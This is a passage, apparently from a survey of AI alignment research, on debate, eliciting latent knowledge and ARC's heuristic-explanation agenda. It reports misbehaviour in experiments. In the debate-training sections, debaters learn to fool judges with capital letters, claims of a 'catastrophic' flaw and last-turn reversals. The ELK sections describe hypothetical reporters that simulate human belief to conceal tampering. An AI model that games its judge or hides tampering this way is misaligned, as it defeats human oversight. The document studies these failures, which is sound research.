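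Barnes saw two remaining hopes. The first is that the problem is rare, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to build for most claims or because honest debaters can usually find a short and stable argument. The human debaters of 2020 might have done better by using more independent lines of evidence. The second is a game whose rules separate out the cases where the debaters understand the subject well enough to find an error if there was one. A mathematician can often see quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, but not which range of numbers contains a factor of a given number.

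*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) showed exactly where stability stops helping. Its game is simpler and covers the same class of problems. Alice splits a claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob can win at once by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, he picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues from it.

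| What the conclusion needs | ρ | Chance that one random pick exposes a false conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of papers, when Alice says two thirds support it | 4 | at least 1 in 4 |
| A majority of 99 papers, when Alice says 50 support it | 50 | at least 1 in 50 |
| All of 1,000 steps | 1,000 | at least 1 in 1,000 |

Over d levels, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, so the judge may have to run the debate many times. This guarantee holds for every question, and honesty is each agent's best strategy whatever the other does. Bob also has a definite procedure to follow, which removes one of the gaps in the prover–estimator proof.

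Li and colleagues then proved that no game can do much better if the only way to learn how a person would judge a claim is to ask them. A checker who must be right at least 90% of the time needs at least 0.8 × ρᵈ human judgements, which is 800 for the 1,000-step argument. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano had written that they couldn't see a way to tell the two kinds of argument apart. Within this model, any way to do so requires checking most of the steps.

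The result narrows the search for a better repair. Either important questions usually have stable arguments, or researchers must use something the model leaves out, such as regularities in how people judge claims or in what the debaters know. Some such approaches don't need a second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), for example, studies games in which a single AI proves its answer to the judge. Li and colleagues point out that one of that paper's conditions is a special case of their own.

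### Can watching a debate help a weak judge?

Most experiments on debate have tested whether it helps a judge reach the right answer. Before 2025, the results depended heavily on what the judge could see. Debate helped when debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge, as in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat answering the question directly. In 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported that judges answered questions about short stories more accurately when the debaters had been trained this way.

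*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate with judges who started out with strong or mistaken beliefs about disputed factual claims, including claims about COVID-19. With debate, human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and language model judges imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5%.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 human judgements about unfamiliar scientific and technical developments. About half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements in three turns each, of up to 100 words per turn. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the two answers, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that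 could easily be due to chance. When judges' votes were pooled in groups and weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

These are real gains, but a single judge reading one debate was still wrong about four times in ten, when guessing between the two statements would be wrong half the time. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the fall was not statistically significant. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may partly explain these mixed results. It found that in code, logic and mathematics, debate beat a single adviser only when the weak judge was above a certain level of ability.

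### Does training with debate produce better answers?

The 2018 proposal was about training through debate, which was not tested with capable models until 2026. In Brown-Cohen and Kenton's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), from Google DeepMind, Alice solved mathematics problems, Bob criticized the solutions, and a language model judged them. ("RLAIF" is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge, whose scores kept rising while the true accuracy of the solutions peaked early and then fell. With Bob, accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed there. This closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the correct answers.

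But Bob learned to fool the judge too, by using capital letters and claiming a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". Accuracy collapsed when the researchers did not limit the length of Bob's visible criticism. They worried the limit might also keep Bob from explaining a subtle error.

*Research update: RL on Debate Games* (2026) describes a similar failure with smaller models. Qwen3-30B models debated solutions to competition problems before a weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B. Training with debate improved the solutions more than training without a critic, but less than training on the correct answers. The judge also rejected more and more correct solutions. In one version, the critic learned to say at first that a solution appeared correct, then call it wrong in the final turn, when nobody could reply. The main comparison used a single random seed, and the researchers had put more work into the debate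 prompts than into the prompts used without a critic.

In these runs, the critic could easily discredit a true answer before a weak judge. That weakens the hope that the honest side has a natural advantage, but it differs from the obfuscated arguments problem of 2020. The critic exploited the judge's gullibility, so a better judge or a right of reply might fix this failure, whereas obfuscated arguments remain a problem even if the judge makes no mistakes.

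*Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) tested whether the opponent has to improve during training, which it simulated by sampling many responses and keeping the best. More rounds of debate made the judge harder to fool, but optimizing both sides worked no better than optimizing the proposer against a fixed critic. So far, much of the benefit may come from having any critic at all, whereas the theorems concern two agents that each adapt to the other.

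In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to play the prover–estimator game on questions about long passages. Neither agent learned much. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover hardly changed. The subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou blamed a mismatch between the game's incentives and what models can learn through training, and said the failure was not only due to scale. But they listed small models and shallow arguments among their limitations, and said the results did not refute the theory. Since the prover never learned to pursue its reward, the experiment can't show how a more capable model would behave if trained on that reward.

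None of the 2025–2026 experiments described here tested honest arguments against deliberately obfuscated ones. Irving wrote in the discussion of the prover–estimator game that experiments since the original trials had been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes wanted fewer, deeper debates with well-trained judges, and wanted to require very reliable answers rather than a small average gain over some baseline.

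### Why this criticism led somewhere

Barnes and Christiano stated three requirements for an obfuscated argument: it has a few errors, it has too many steps to check, and the debaters can't locate the errors. Each requirement suggested a way to prevent such arguments. Doubly-efficient debate keeps arguments short enough to write out, and the stability condition excludes arguments that a few errors can overturn. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* discusses a way to target the third requirement. Bob challenges Alice to solve related subproblems, to show that problems of that kind can be solved. This works in some cases and fails in others.

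The critics were also the people who most wanted debate to succeed. Christiano had helped propose it, and Irving had raised the general worry early on and later co-wrote the repairs. An outside critic might have stopped at the first dishonest trick that worked, and supporters could then have fixed it and carried on. Barnes and Christiano had already closed the easier loopholes, so vague answers or shifting definitions couldn't explain the remaining failure. Ought's relay of programmers had left many more possible explanations for its results.

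The criticism also set a standard for repairs. A new game has to prevent false arguments from winning, let true ones win, and require no more computation from the honest side than it can perform. Barnes could therefore accept the prover–estimator theorem and still say which part of the problem it left open. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate needs before developers could rely on it.

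By the standard used for Euler's formula, stability counts as a repair wherever someone can calculate ρ, because anyone can then work out whether the guarantee covers a new formal argument. Nobody has shown how often stable arguments exist in ordinary language. Jacob Pfau, commenting on the 2025 announcement, suggested a test in which debaters who have read a textbook proof argue about whether it uses a particular theorem, before a judge who has not seen the proof. The debaters could not settle the question by proving the result another way, so they would have to argue from their sense of what makes a proof natural. The test would show whether such arguments can draw on enough independent evidence to be stable.

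## Eliciting latent knowledge: a public contest in counterexamples

Amplification and debate are ways to help people judge answers they could not check alone. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked what could still go wrong if such methods worked as well as anyone hoped. They worried about inaccessible information, which had already limited amplification. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training an AI to report what it knows when that information is inaccessible. The knowledge is "latent" because it affects the network's internal computation without appearing in its output.

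### The diamond and the camera

In the report's example, an AI runs a vault that holds a diamond. The vault has a camera and more locks, motors and other devices than any person could coordinate. A part of the AI called the predictor predicts the video that would result from an action, and the AI chooses its actions based on these predictions. It may therefore replace the diamond with a copy or feed the camera a false picture, as in Christiano's earlier story about a plan that fakes the video.

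If the predictor correctly predicts the false picture, something in its computation must reflect the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore wanted to add a second output to the network, the reporter, which would use the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People could reject any plan for which the answer was no, even if they didn't understand how the theft would work.

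Because nobody had defined what it means for a network to know something, Christiano and colleagues considered only clear cases. A breaker has to argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows better. A diamond that has left the building qualifies. A failure involving miasma, the bad air people once blamed for disease, would not, because the idea is too loose for an answer about it to be clearly wrong. Christiano and colleagues expected the field to have made significant progress by the time anyone had to argue about what a model "really" knew. Their approach is sensible because a proposal that fails a clear case fails under any reasonable definition, though judging a proposal that passed every clear case would still require the definition.

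To describe failures precisely, Christiano and colleagues assumed that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which. People reason with a different Bayes net. There are then two very different ways for a reporter to answer questions:

- The direct translator converts the values of the predictor's variables into values of the human ones. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, for example, while people think in terms of "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and looks up which description fits.
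- The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

If a robber leaves a convincing fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

### Four rounds of the game

The builder first proposes to train the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence, such as questions about a weak AI whose tampering is obvious, in the hope that it will then answer harder questions honestly. The breaker's counterexample is the human simulator, a reporter that gives the answer a person would believe. On easy questions, what people believe is also true, so an honest reporter and the human simulator both get a perfect score, and nobody can tell which one training will produce. If people mislabel even one example, the human simulator does better because it copies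 the mistake. The next proposal therefore needs examples that would fool an observer but still have correct labels.

A trusted person could provide examples of undetected tampering by operating the vault and trying to fool the people watching. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. The operator supplies the label, so a reporter that simulates this observer gets the question wrong. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all 100 weaknesses, would match every label. It would still miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no person knows. No operator could have produced an example of such an attack, so the builder now has to expand what people know.

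In the third round, AI assistants do science and teach the operator what they discover. Christiano and colleagues granted that debate or amplification could make these assistants honest. The breaker replies that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, may learn some things far more efficiently than science does. A future version of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, might take much less compute to train than a system that could also explain why each protein folds as it does. A solution has to be competitive, so it can't rely on unlimited science. The reporter can then simulate the best-informed person that a limited amount of science can produce, and it will miss any tampering that person would miss.

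Imitative generalization has the problem described earlier, because the notes that predict best might not mention diamonds. Christiano and colleagues concluded that better labels were not enough and turned to regularizers, penalties that favor one network over another during training when both fit the data.

The builder, for example, penalizes reporters for relying on later parts of the predictor's computation. The predictor computes what happens in the vault before it computes what the camera shows. Suppose a robber takes the diamond and leaves a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen later rips. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the human simulator needs the later computation of whether the screen rips.

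The breaker then describes a more careful robber, who first rigs the camera to show the diamond whatever happens and will steal it only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can tell what people will believe, but not yet whether the robber will steal the diamond. A reporter that stops there and answers "safe" saves computation. To rule out such a reporter, the builder might check whether a reporter's answers are consistent across many situations. A dishonest reporter might learn to pass these checks too, although Christiano and colleagues called their argument for this "very far from watertight".

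### Why one counterexample goes so far

Let H(x) be the answer that people would give in situation x, with whatever training and help they have, and let T(x) be the direct translator's answer. Training on people's labels counts the situations in which a reporter's answer differs from H(x):

errors of the human simulator = number of x where H(x) ≠ H(x) = 0

errors of the direct translator = number of x where T(x) ≠ H(x) ≥ 0

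Choosing different situations can never make the direct translator score better than the human simulator. Using better-informed people doesn't help either, because that changes H, and the human simulator changes with it. The breaker has a method for turning any source of human labels into a counterexample.

The recipe only works if a network can compute H efficiently, and regularizers are meant to exploit this. A penalty on complexity favours the direct translator if translating is simpler than modelling how a person thinks. The breaker responds by making the predictor larger. The human simulator's model of a person stays the same size, but the direct translator has to link "people in the room" to molecules, then to atoms, then to fields, and eventually becomes more complex than the human simulator.

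A penalty on computing time is harder to refute, because the direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a well-chosen set of questions would make the human simulator too slow. So the human simulator is a strong objection to any plan that relies only on human labels, but a weaker one to plans that penalize computing time. Christiano gave a 50% chance that ELK has a worst-case solution, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

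### The prize contest

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) paid outsiders to play the builder. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a training strategy. An entry had to work in a world with nine listed features, such as an arbitrarily large predictor, or show that some of those features were impossible or inconsistent with each other. It could qualify without solving the problem, as long as ARC would need to add something new to the list to defeat it. The top prize was for an idea that ARC had not considered and that was either very promising or required a new idea to break.

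Some of the listed features came from earlier exchanges, which ARC described in *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*. One proposal was to ask a second AI for an experiment that would expose any tampering. But that AI could propose an experiment that did the tampering itself, making an honest vault look suspicious. A builder might therefore count a vault as suspicious only if a short series of actions exposes a problem, since tampering from scratch should take longer. ARC imagined an AI for which 10N + 100 steps of tampering take N steps to undo. Simple tampering that takes 200 steps can be exposed in 10. But exposing 3,100 steps of tampering takes 300 steps, which is longer than simple tampering from scratch, so the vault with the most tampering looks the safest.

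ARC received 197 proposals. According to Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, it awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000. ARC sorted about 90% of the entries into families according to the counterexamples that defeated them. Six families won prizes:

| Proposal | Why it might favour honesty | Counterexample |
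|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that help a second AI with some task | True answers carry useful information in a simple form | The reporter hides a code in details nobody can check, such as events on the far side of the moon |
| Require small changes in the predictor's state to cause only small changes in the answers | The human simulator's answer flips when tampering becomes just too quick to see | If the predictor stores facts as sentences, adding the word "not" is a small change that reverses the truth |
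| Penalize reading many parts of the predictor | The human simulator needs the whole video | Fewer parts may be enough to tell what people will believe than what is true |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter reads it | The reporter loses the detail it needs to simulate a person | The best compression may itself simulate a person and keep only what that person would believe |
| Use the reporter to edit the predictor's state, then check whether the results are plausible | Only an honest reporter should point to the real causes | The reporter treats the edit as a signal and describes the imaginary situation that people expect |
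| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | Each small update should preserve honesty | The predictor starts to use a new way of reasoning, for which a human simulator is easier to add |

Abram Demski, who later wrote *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, proposed the edits to the predictor's state. One proposal that earned only honourable mentions would reward reporters whose answers differ between situations that look the same on camera. A human simulator can earn the reward by picking at random among the situations a person would consider possible.

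### What a contest judged by its authors can show

The contest is decent evidence that ARC's list covered the ideas most people think of first. ARC had already considered most of the submitted approaches, and was surprised by how often entrants converged on the same ones. The contest also showed that the list was incomplete. For example, ARC had to make what it called a substantive further pessimistic assumption about the world to defeat the proposals that used a second AI, and it wasn't sure that the counterexample to the compression proposals was computationally feasible.

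These extra assumptions matter more than the prize rules suggest. A proposal that handles the first nine features fails only in a world that has all nine and a tenth, which is less likely. But to win, entrants had to show that a feature was impossible or contradictory, not just rare.

The contest can't show that the losing proposals would fail in practice, or that ELK has no solution. ARC wrote the problem, devised the counterexamples, and awarded the money at its own discretion. It also decided whether each counterexample applied, and nobody outside ARC had the job of checking those decisions. ARC acknowledged making many "fuzzy judgment calls" and using slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Prizes for ELK proposals*, one entrant posted two short proposals that ARC thought existing counterexamples covered, and asked ARC to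 explain why.

ARC also ran the contest mainly for reasons other than measuring how hard the problem was. The essay *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* described the contest as mostly a way to find researchers ARC might hire, and ARC said that a major purpose was to help people understand its method. A contest can serve both purposes well even if its judges sometimes get a counterexample wrong. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* names Holden Karnofsky, a member of ARC's board, as an entrant who would have won $15,000 if he had been eligible.

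### Do the counterexamples describe real networks?

An obvious objection is that nobody trains a predictor that reasons with a tidy Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues agreed that a real network would be messier, but gave three reasons to study the tidy case anyway. The first is that a tidy predictor is possible, and a worst-case solution has to work in every possible case. The second is that a messy network probably does something similar at least some of the time. The third is that it would be strange if a method could get honest answers from a messy network but not from a tidy one.

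The third reply is the most convincing, because the human simulator doesn't depend on the predictor being tidy. But the counterexamples also assume that direct translation is harder than simulating a person, and the objection applies to that assumption too. Christiano and colleagues admitted that their example of a predictor with ever more layers of physics was not particularly realistic. In its post on counterexamples, ARC claimed only that the failures were possible and did not estimate their probability. The counterexamples therefore refute claims that a method is guaranteed to work, but a developer can't use them to judge which of two imperfect methods is more likely to work.

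*Is ELK enough?* raised the opposite concern, that even a full solution might not protect the diamond. It described plausible predictors for which an honest translation would still be "Yes, the diamond is in the vault", no matter where the diamond was. If predictors worked this way, safety would require more than solving ELK.

Researchers can also study what real networks do. Several groups have tried to read knowledge directly from the internal activity of language models.

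### A search for knowledge without labels

People's labels contain people's mistakes, so Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", they gave the model one text that ended in "Yes" (x⁺) and another that ended in "No" (x⁻), and recorded the network's internal activity for each. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that turns this activity into a probability p that the text is true. The probe minimizes

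[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is meant to prevent the probe from outputting 50% for everything.

CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average across ten sets of questions and five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own adjusted answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. When a prompt full of wrong answers misled one model, its own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. Burns and colleagues argued that truth is consistent in a way that few other features of a language model are likely to be.

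Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can have the same consistency. Let h(q) be 1 if question q contains an even number of letters and 0 if it doesn't. Set p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). The two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms are zero. The probe therefore gets a perfect score, even though it has only learned to count letters. They also proved that, with a slightly corrected formula, any probe can be turned into another with the same score that gives any chosen set of answers.

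The theorems don't show that training will find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. In the first, they ended each prompt about a film review with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy at judging whether the review was positive fell to chance, and many of the CCS probes instead detected perfectly which word the prompt contained. In a more realistic test, the prompt said whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive, and the probes learned Alice's opinion. In a third test, the prompt explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave the same wrong answers.

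Learning Alice's opinion resembles the human simulator, because in both cases the method finds what somebody believes when the researchers wanted the truth. Farquhar and colleagues pointed out that the test with the stated opinion has a simpler explanation, since the probe may only be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice. Because CCS has an exact formula, they could also prove that the formula does not single out knowledge, which ARC could not do for its stories. The proof covers every method that relies only on this kind of consistency. Burns had suggested that a model would have only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubted this, because representing the beliefs of many different groups helps a model predict internet text. They also speculated that methods with more consistency rules would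 have similar trouble.

### Models trained to give wrong answers

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built a test by training language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appeared. On addition problems, for example, a model with "Bob" in its prompt should accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They trained a "quirky" model for each combination of eight base models and 12 sets of questions, 96 in all.

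Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. A probe could learn to detect either the truth or whatever the model was about to answer, since the two are the same for Alice. This is the same ambiguity as in the first round of the ELK game. In the networks' middle layers, the probes mostly learned the truth. The best method recovered 75% of the performance gap between Bob's knowledge and Alice's. In later layers, the probes sometimes matched the model's wrong answers.

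The best method used correct labels. CCS, which uses no labels, recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions. That removes its main attraction, which was that it could be trained on questions nobody can answer. Mallen and colleagues also used the probes to build an alarm that could usually tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's without having seen any of Bob's.

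These results are evidence against the worry that a reporter trained on easy questions will usually go wrong. But the models already had the knowledge to answer correctly before anyone taught them Bob's errors, and nothing in their training rewarded them for hiding it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) later tested several ways for an auditor to extract a secret that a model had been trained to keep, including asking the model to write the user's side of a conversation.

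### Newer tests

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) described another method that needs no labels, which searches for a set of answers that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. To test its limits, the researchers invented a judge who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only which poem was better. The method did no better than chance, because it could find only concepts that the model already associated with the question.

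Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argued that earlier tests had been too easy. They tested methods that use no labels and methods that train on easy questions, as in ARC's first round. They used three kinds of dataset. The first contained a feature more prominent than truth, the second contained almost no false or harmful examples, and the third included questions with no right answer. No method worked reliably on any of the three. When asked which political statements were factually correct, most methods sorted them by political leaning. Combining several probes helped only partly. ARC had given a reason to expect this during the contest, objecting that a group of reporters can help only if at least one is already honest.

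*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tested an idea very close to one that ARC had rejected. Some entrants had proposed training a reporter on the judgements of increasingly careful people, with each judgement labelled by how careful the person was, and then asking for the answer that a perfect judge would accept. ARC objected that the reporter might behave badly when given a label that was absent from its training data.

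In one of Harris and colleagues' experiments, a model checked one-digit sums and earned rewards for agreeing with a user's wrong answers. Each prompt stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. After training, they described an evaluator who could not be swayed at all, a description the model had never seen. Accuracy averaged 73.8%, compared with 51.5% for training without the descriptions. In six of the nine training runs the model learned to follow the description, and in the other three it kept agreeing with the user. In the other experiment, they trained a model on politically slanted articles labelled with their slant, then asked it for unbiased ones. Its articles regained a little under half of the even-handedness lost by training on the same articles without labels.

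So a model can sometimes extrapolate to a better judge than any it saw in training, and ARC's counterexample did not rule this out. But a perfect judge of one-digit sums believes the truth, so a human simulator and a direct translator would give the same answers, and the experiment can't distinguish them. The quirky models have the same limitation, because a well-informed person could answer their questions too. A better test needs questions that people get wrong but that researchers can check in some other way. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* includes such a task, guessing a blogger's gender from the blog's text. Language models are much better at this than people, and the bloggers' genders are on record. Prompting a model with people's guesses did not bring out all of its ability.

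## ARC's search for explanations of neural networks: from a broad hope to a testable bet

The ELK contest ended without a way to train an honest reporter. ARC has since looked for something more general, a formal explanation of why a trained network behaves as it does. One algorithm would build the explanation while the network trains. The explanation could be as large as the network and as hard for people to read, because a second algorithm would use it to answer questions about what the network will do.

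One such question is how often the network will do something disastrous. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the three are independent, a catastrophe should happen about once in 10¹⁸ inputs. Developers could estimate this rate from about three million test runs, enough to estimate how often each condition holds, instead of the roughly 10¹⁸ runs they would need to observe a catastrophe. They could then train the network to lower the estimate without ever seeing it fail.

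ARC calls the second use mechanistic anomaly detection. In the story of the vault, the camera normally shows the diamond because the diamond is there. If the camera shows it because someone has faked the picture, that explanation no longer accounts for the footage, and an alarm could go off even though the picture looks fine.

ARC expects these explanations to be heuristic arguments, which give good reason to expect something without proving it. The standard example is the argument that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime. If p and p + 2 were prime independently of each other, there would be roughly N/(ln N)² pairs below N, which grows without limit as N increases. They are not quite independent (if p is odd, so is p + 2), but correcting for this changes the total only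 by a constant factor. Mathematicians generally find this argument convincing. ARC wants to treat a network the same way, presuming that its parts are independent until someone points out a reason they are not.

### Matolcsi's criticism from inside

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of it. With ARC's support, he published a series of posts on the theory's obstacles, and ARC announced the series on its blog. While on the staff, he had volunteered to write up the plans but never managed to describe them in a way that sounded right to Christiano and his colleague Mark Xu, who knew the plans best. He warned that his posts probably still got some things wrong. An outsider would have been even less likely to criticize the right version of the plans.

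Matolcsi first doubted that ARC could create the formal language its explanations need. Mathematicians have long used heuristic arguments, but they have no formal language for them as they do for proofs. ARC had tried to develop one, but Matolcsi thought it had not got very far, and ARC had made the project a low priority. ARC also believed that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation not much longer than the fact itself. Its researchers could find one for most of the famous theorems and conjectures they looked at, but not for the Hadamard conjecture, a simple statement about square tables of 1s and −1s that mathematicians overwhelmingly expect to be true. ARC was therefore more or less committed to believing that the conjecture is false or that everyone had missed a simple reason for it.

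Matolcsi's biggest worry was behaviour that has no explanation inside the network. Given the word "Barack", the early language model GPT-2 continues with "Obama" because of American history, but the network has only learned that one word follows the other. An explanation of the network has to include regularities like this as brute facts. But if it can also include "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" as a brute fact, we can't use it to detect a model that behaves well only until it has a chance to do otherwise. Matolcsi noticed that ARC tended to postpone its hardest questions until it could solve this problem, and he came to think that the project would probably fail here.

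ARC planned to score explanations by quality rather than draw a sharp line between the two kinds of fact. A search with a limited computing budget would then explain the most important things first. Matolcsi doubted that anyone could define such a score. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory that connects them. An explanation that mentions gravity seems better than one that lists two separate facts. But a search rewarded for finding the better explanation might use its whole budget rediscovering Newton's physics, which the model never learned, and never reach anything to do with deception. ARC could limit the search to what the model understands, but it would then have to define what a model understands, a problem the ELK report had put off by considering only clear cases.

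Explanations that refer to goals raise a similar problem. People can expect a shop to have food without knowing where it comes from, because the staff are competent and want to fill the shelves. In a world full of agents, any short explanation has to include steps like this. But "the AI is competent and wants the camera to show a diamond" fits both an honest guard and one that fakes the picture. Matolcsi never learned how much of this kind of explanation ARC would allow. He also noted that the explanation has to grow alongside the network from the start of training. If a company only adds training to a model it built years ago, ARC might have to ask it to retrain the model from scratch.

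Matolcsi gave ARC's full plan a roughly 0% chance of working, and reported that his colleagues usually said 10–20%. Most of his objections concern parts of the plan that don't exist yet and look extremely hard to build, so the objections can't show that the plan is impossible. He said he would be extremely impressed if a single method could explain several small networks trained on different algorithmic tasks, and that he would then take seriously the idea that it might extend to realistic cases.

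### What Hilton conceded

Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, thought Matolcsi had described the plans and the usual objections well. In his view, the best argument for the agenda rested on an intermediate goal, a formal framework for heuristic arguments that researchers could convincingly apply to neural networks. He expected that such a framework would very likely be useful for something, even if the two planned applications had to change. That is a retreat, because Hilton answers objections to a particular route to safety by no longer relying on any particular route.

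Matolcsi replied that even this goal requires a way to deal with brute facts, and asked for an example of a worthwhile goal that doesn't. After discussing it with others, Hilton agreed that ARC could not avoid the question in any realistic application, because any model that might be dangerously misaligned will have learned from real-world data. They found one possible exception, estimating the chance of a formally defined catastrophe on formally defined inputs, but did not find it compelling. Another commenter suggested making the whole problem mathematical by having a generative network produce the inputs, but that network would also have learned from real data and would need to be explained too. Hilton still thought it would be easier to develop heuristic explanations first, but now saw value in working on both problems at once.

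In a related admission to a different critic, Hilton listed versions of ARC's agenda from least to most specific and said he thought ARC had focused too much on the most specific one, which set out detailed properties that any estimator should have. He felt comfortable defending the least specific, which is to look for mathematical explanations of networks instead of stories that people can follow. He wanted ARC to look for concrete cases that would quickly either destroy its confidence in its intuitions or make them more convincing to others. Without such cases, dropping the detailed requirements would only have made the agenda harder to criticize.

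### The motte-and-bailey charge

The mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob spent about three months at ARC on a work trial and came away thinking that its agenda was a motte-and-bailey, a fallacy in which someone makes an ambitious claim and, when challenged, defends a modest one as if the two were the same. Here the modest claim was that simple statistical assumptions work surprisingly often, both in number theory and in models of the world. The ambitious claim was that a single formal language could combine such assumptions with logical proof. Vaintrob saw no connection between the two claims. The colours of cats also follow statistical laws, but that doesn't imply a unified theory of statistics and cats.

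In *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, Vaintrob largely withdrew the charge after talking with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and thinking about circuits that behave in surprising ways. Suppose one output bit of a circuit is always 0. The bit might depend on only three input bits. These have eight combinations, so a randomly chosen rule gives 0 for all of them with probability 1/2⁸, or 1 in 256, which is not very surprising. Alternatively, the circuit might search for exceptions to a theorem and output 1 only if it finds one. A complete list of reasons why circuits surprise us has to include both statistical reasons, like the first, and logical reasons, like the second. ARC had therefore found a real class of questions in which the two belong together.

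Vaintrob still thought that ARC's results were not yet exciting enough to justify the approach, and that the twin-prime example was a poor way to introduce it. He also expected that heuristic arguments would help little against deception that relies on cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals no more than running it. ARC researcher Michael Winer accepts in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026) that such scrambling would make some finished networks hopeless to analyse. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record each piece of structure as it forms.

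This critic had tried for months to understand the plan, with its authors nearby, and still missed an essential part of it. Several people at ARC had mentioned that part to him, but he had not understood why it mattered.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

Vaintrob had missed the no-coincidence principle. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed this principle, which holds that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, rather than the expected 10%, some property of π should explain the excess, even if nobody could prove it. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this into an exact claim about circuits. ARC formulated the claim in 2023 and thinks the whole agenda depends on it at least partly.

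A reversible circuit passes a string of bits through many small gates and never turns two different inputs into the same output. Take a reversible circuit C with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there exists an algorithm V that runs in polynomial time, reads a circuit C and a string of advice π, and meets two conditions:

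- For every C that has property P, there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V(C, π) = 1.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits C, there is no such π.

Property P is an outrageous coincidence because a random circuit has so many chances to violate it. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each gives an output ending in n zeros with probability about 2⁻ⁿ. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle of its inputs, the probability that none of them does is

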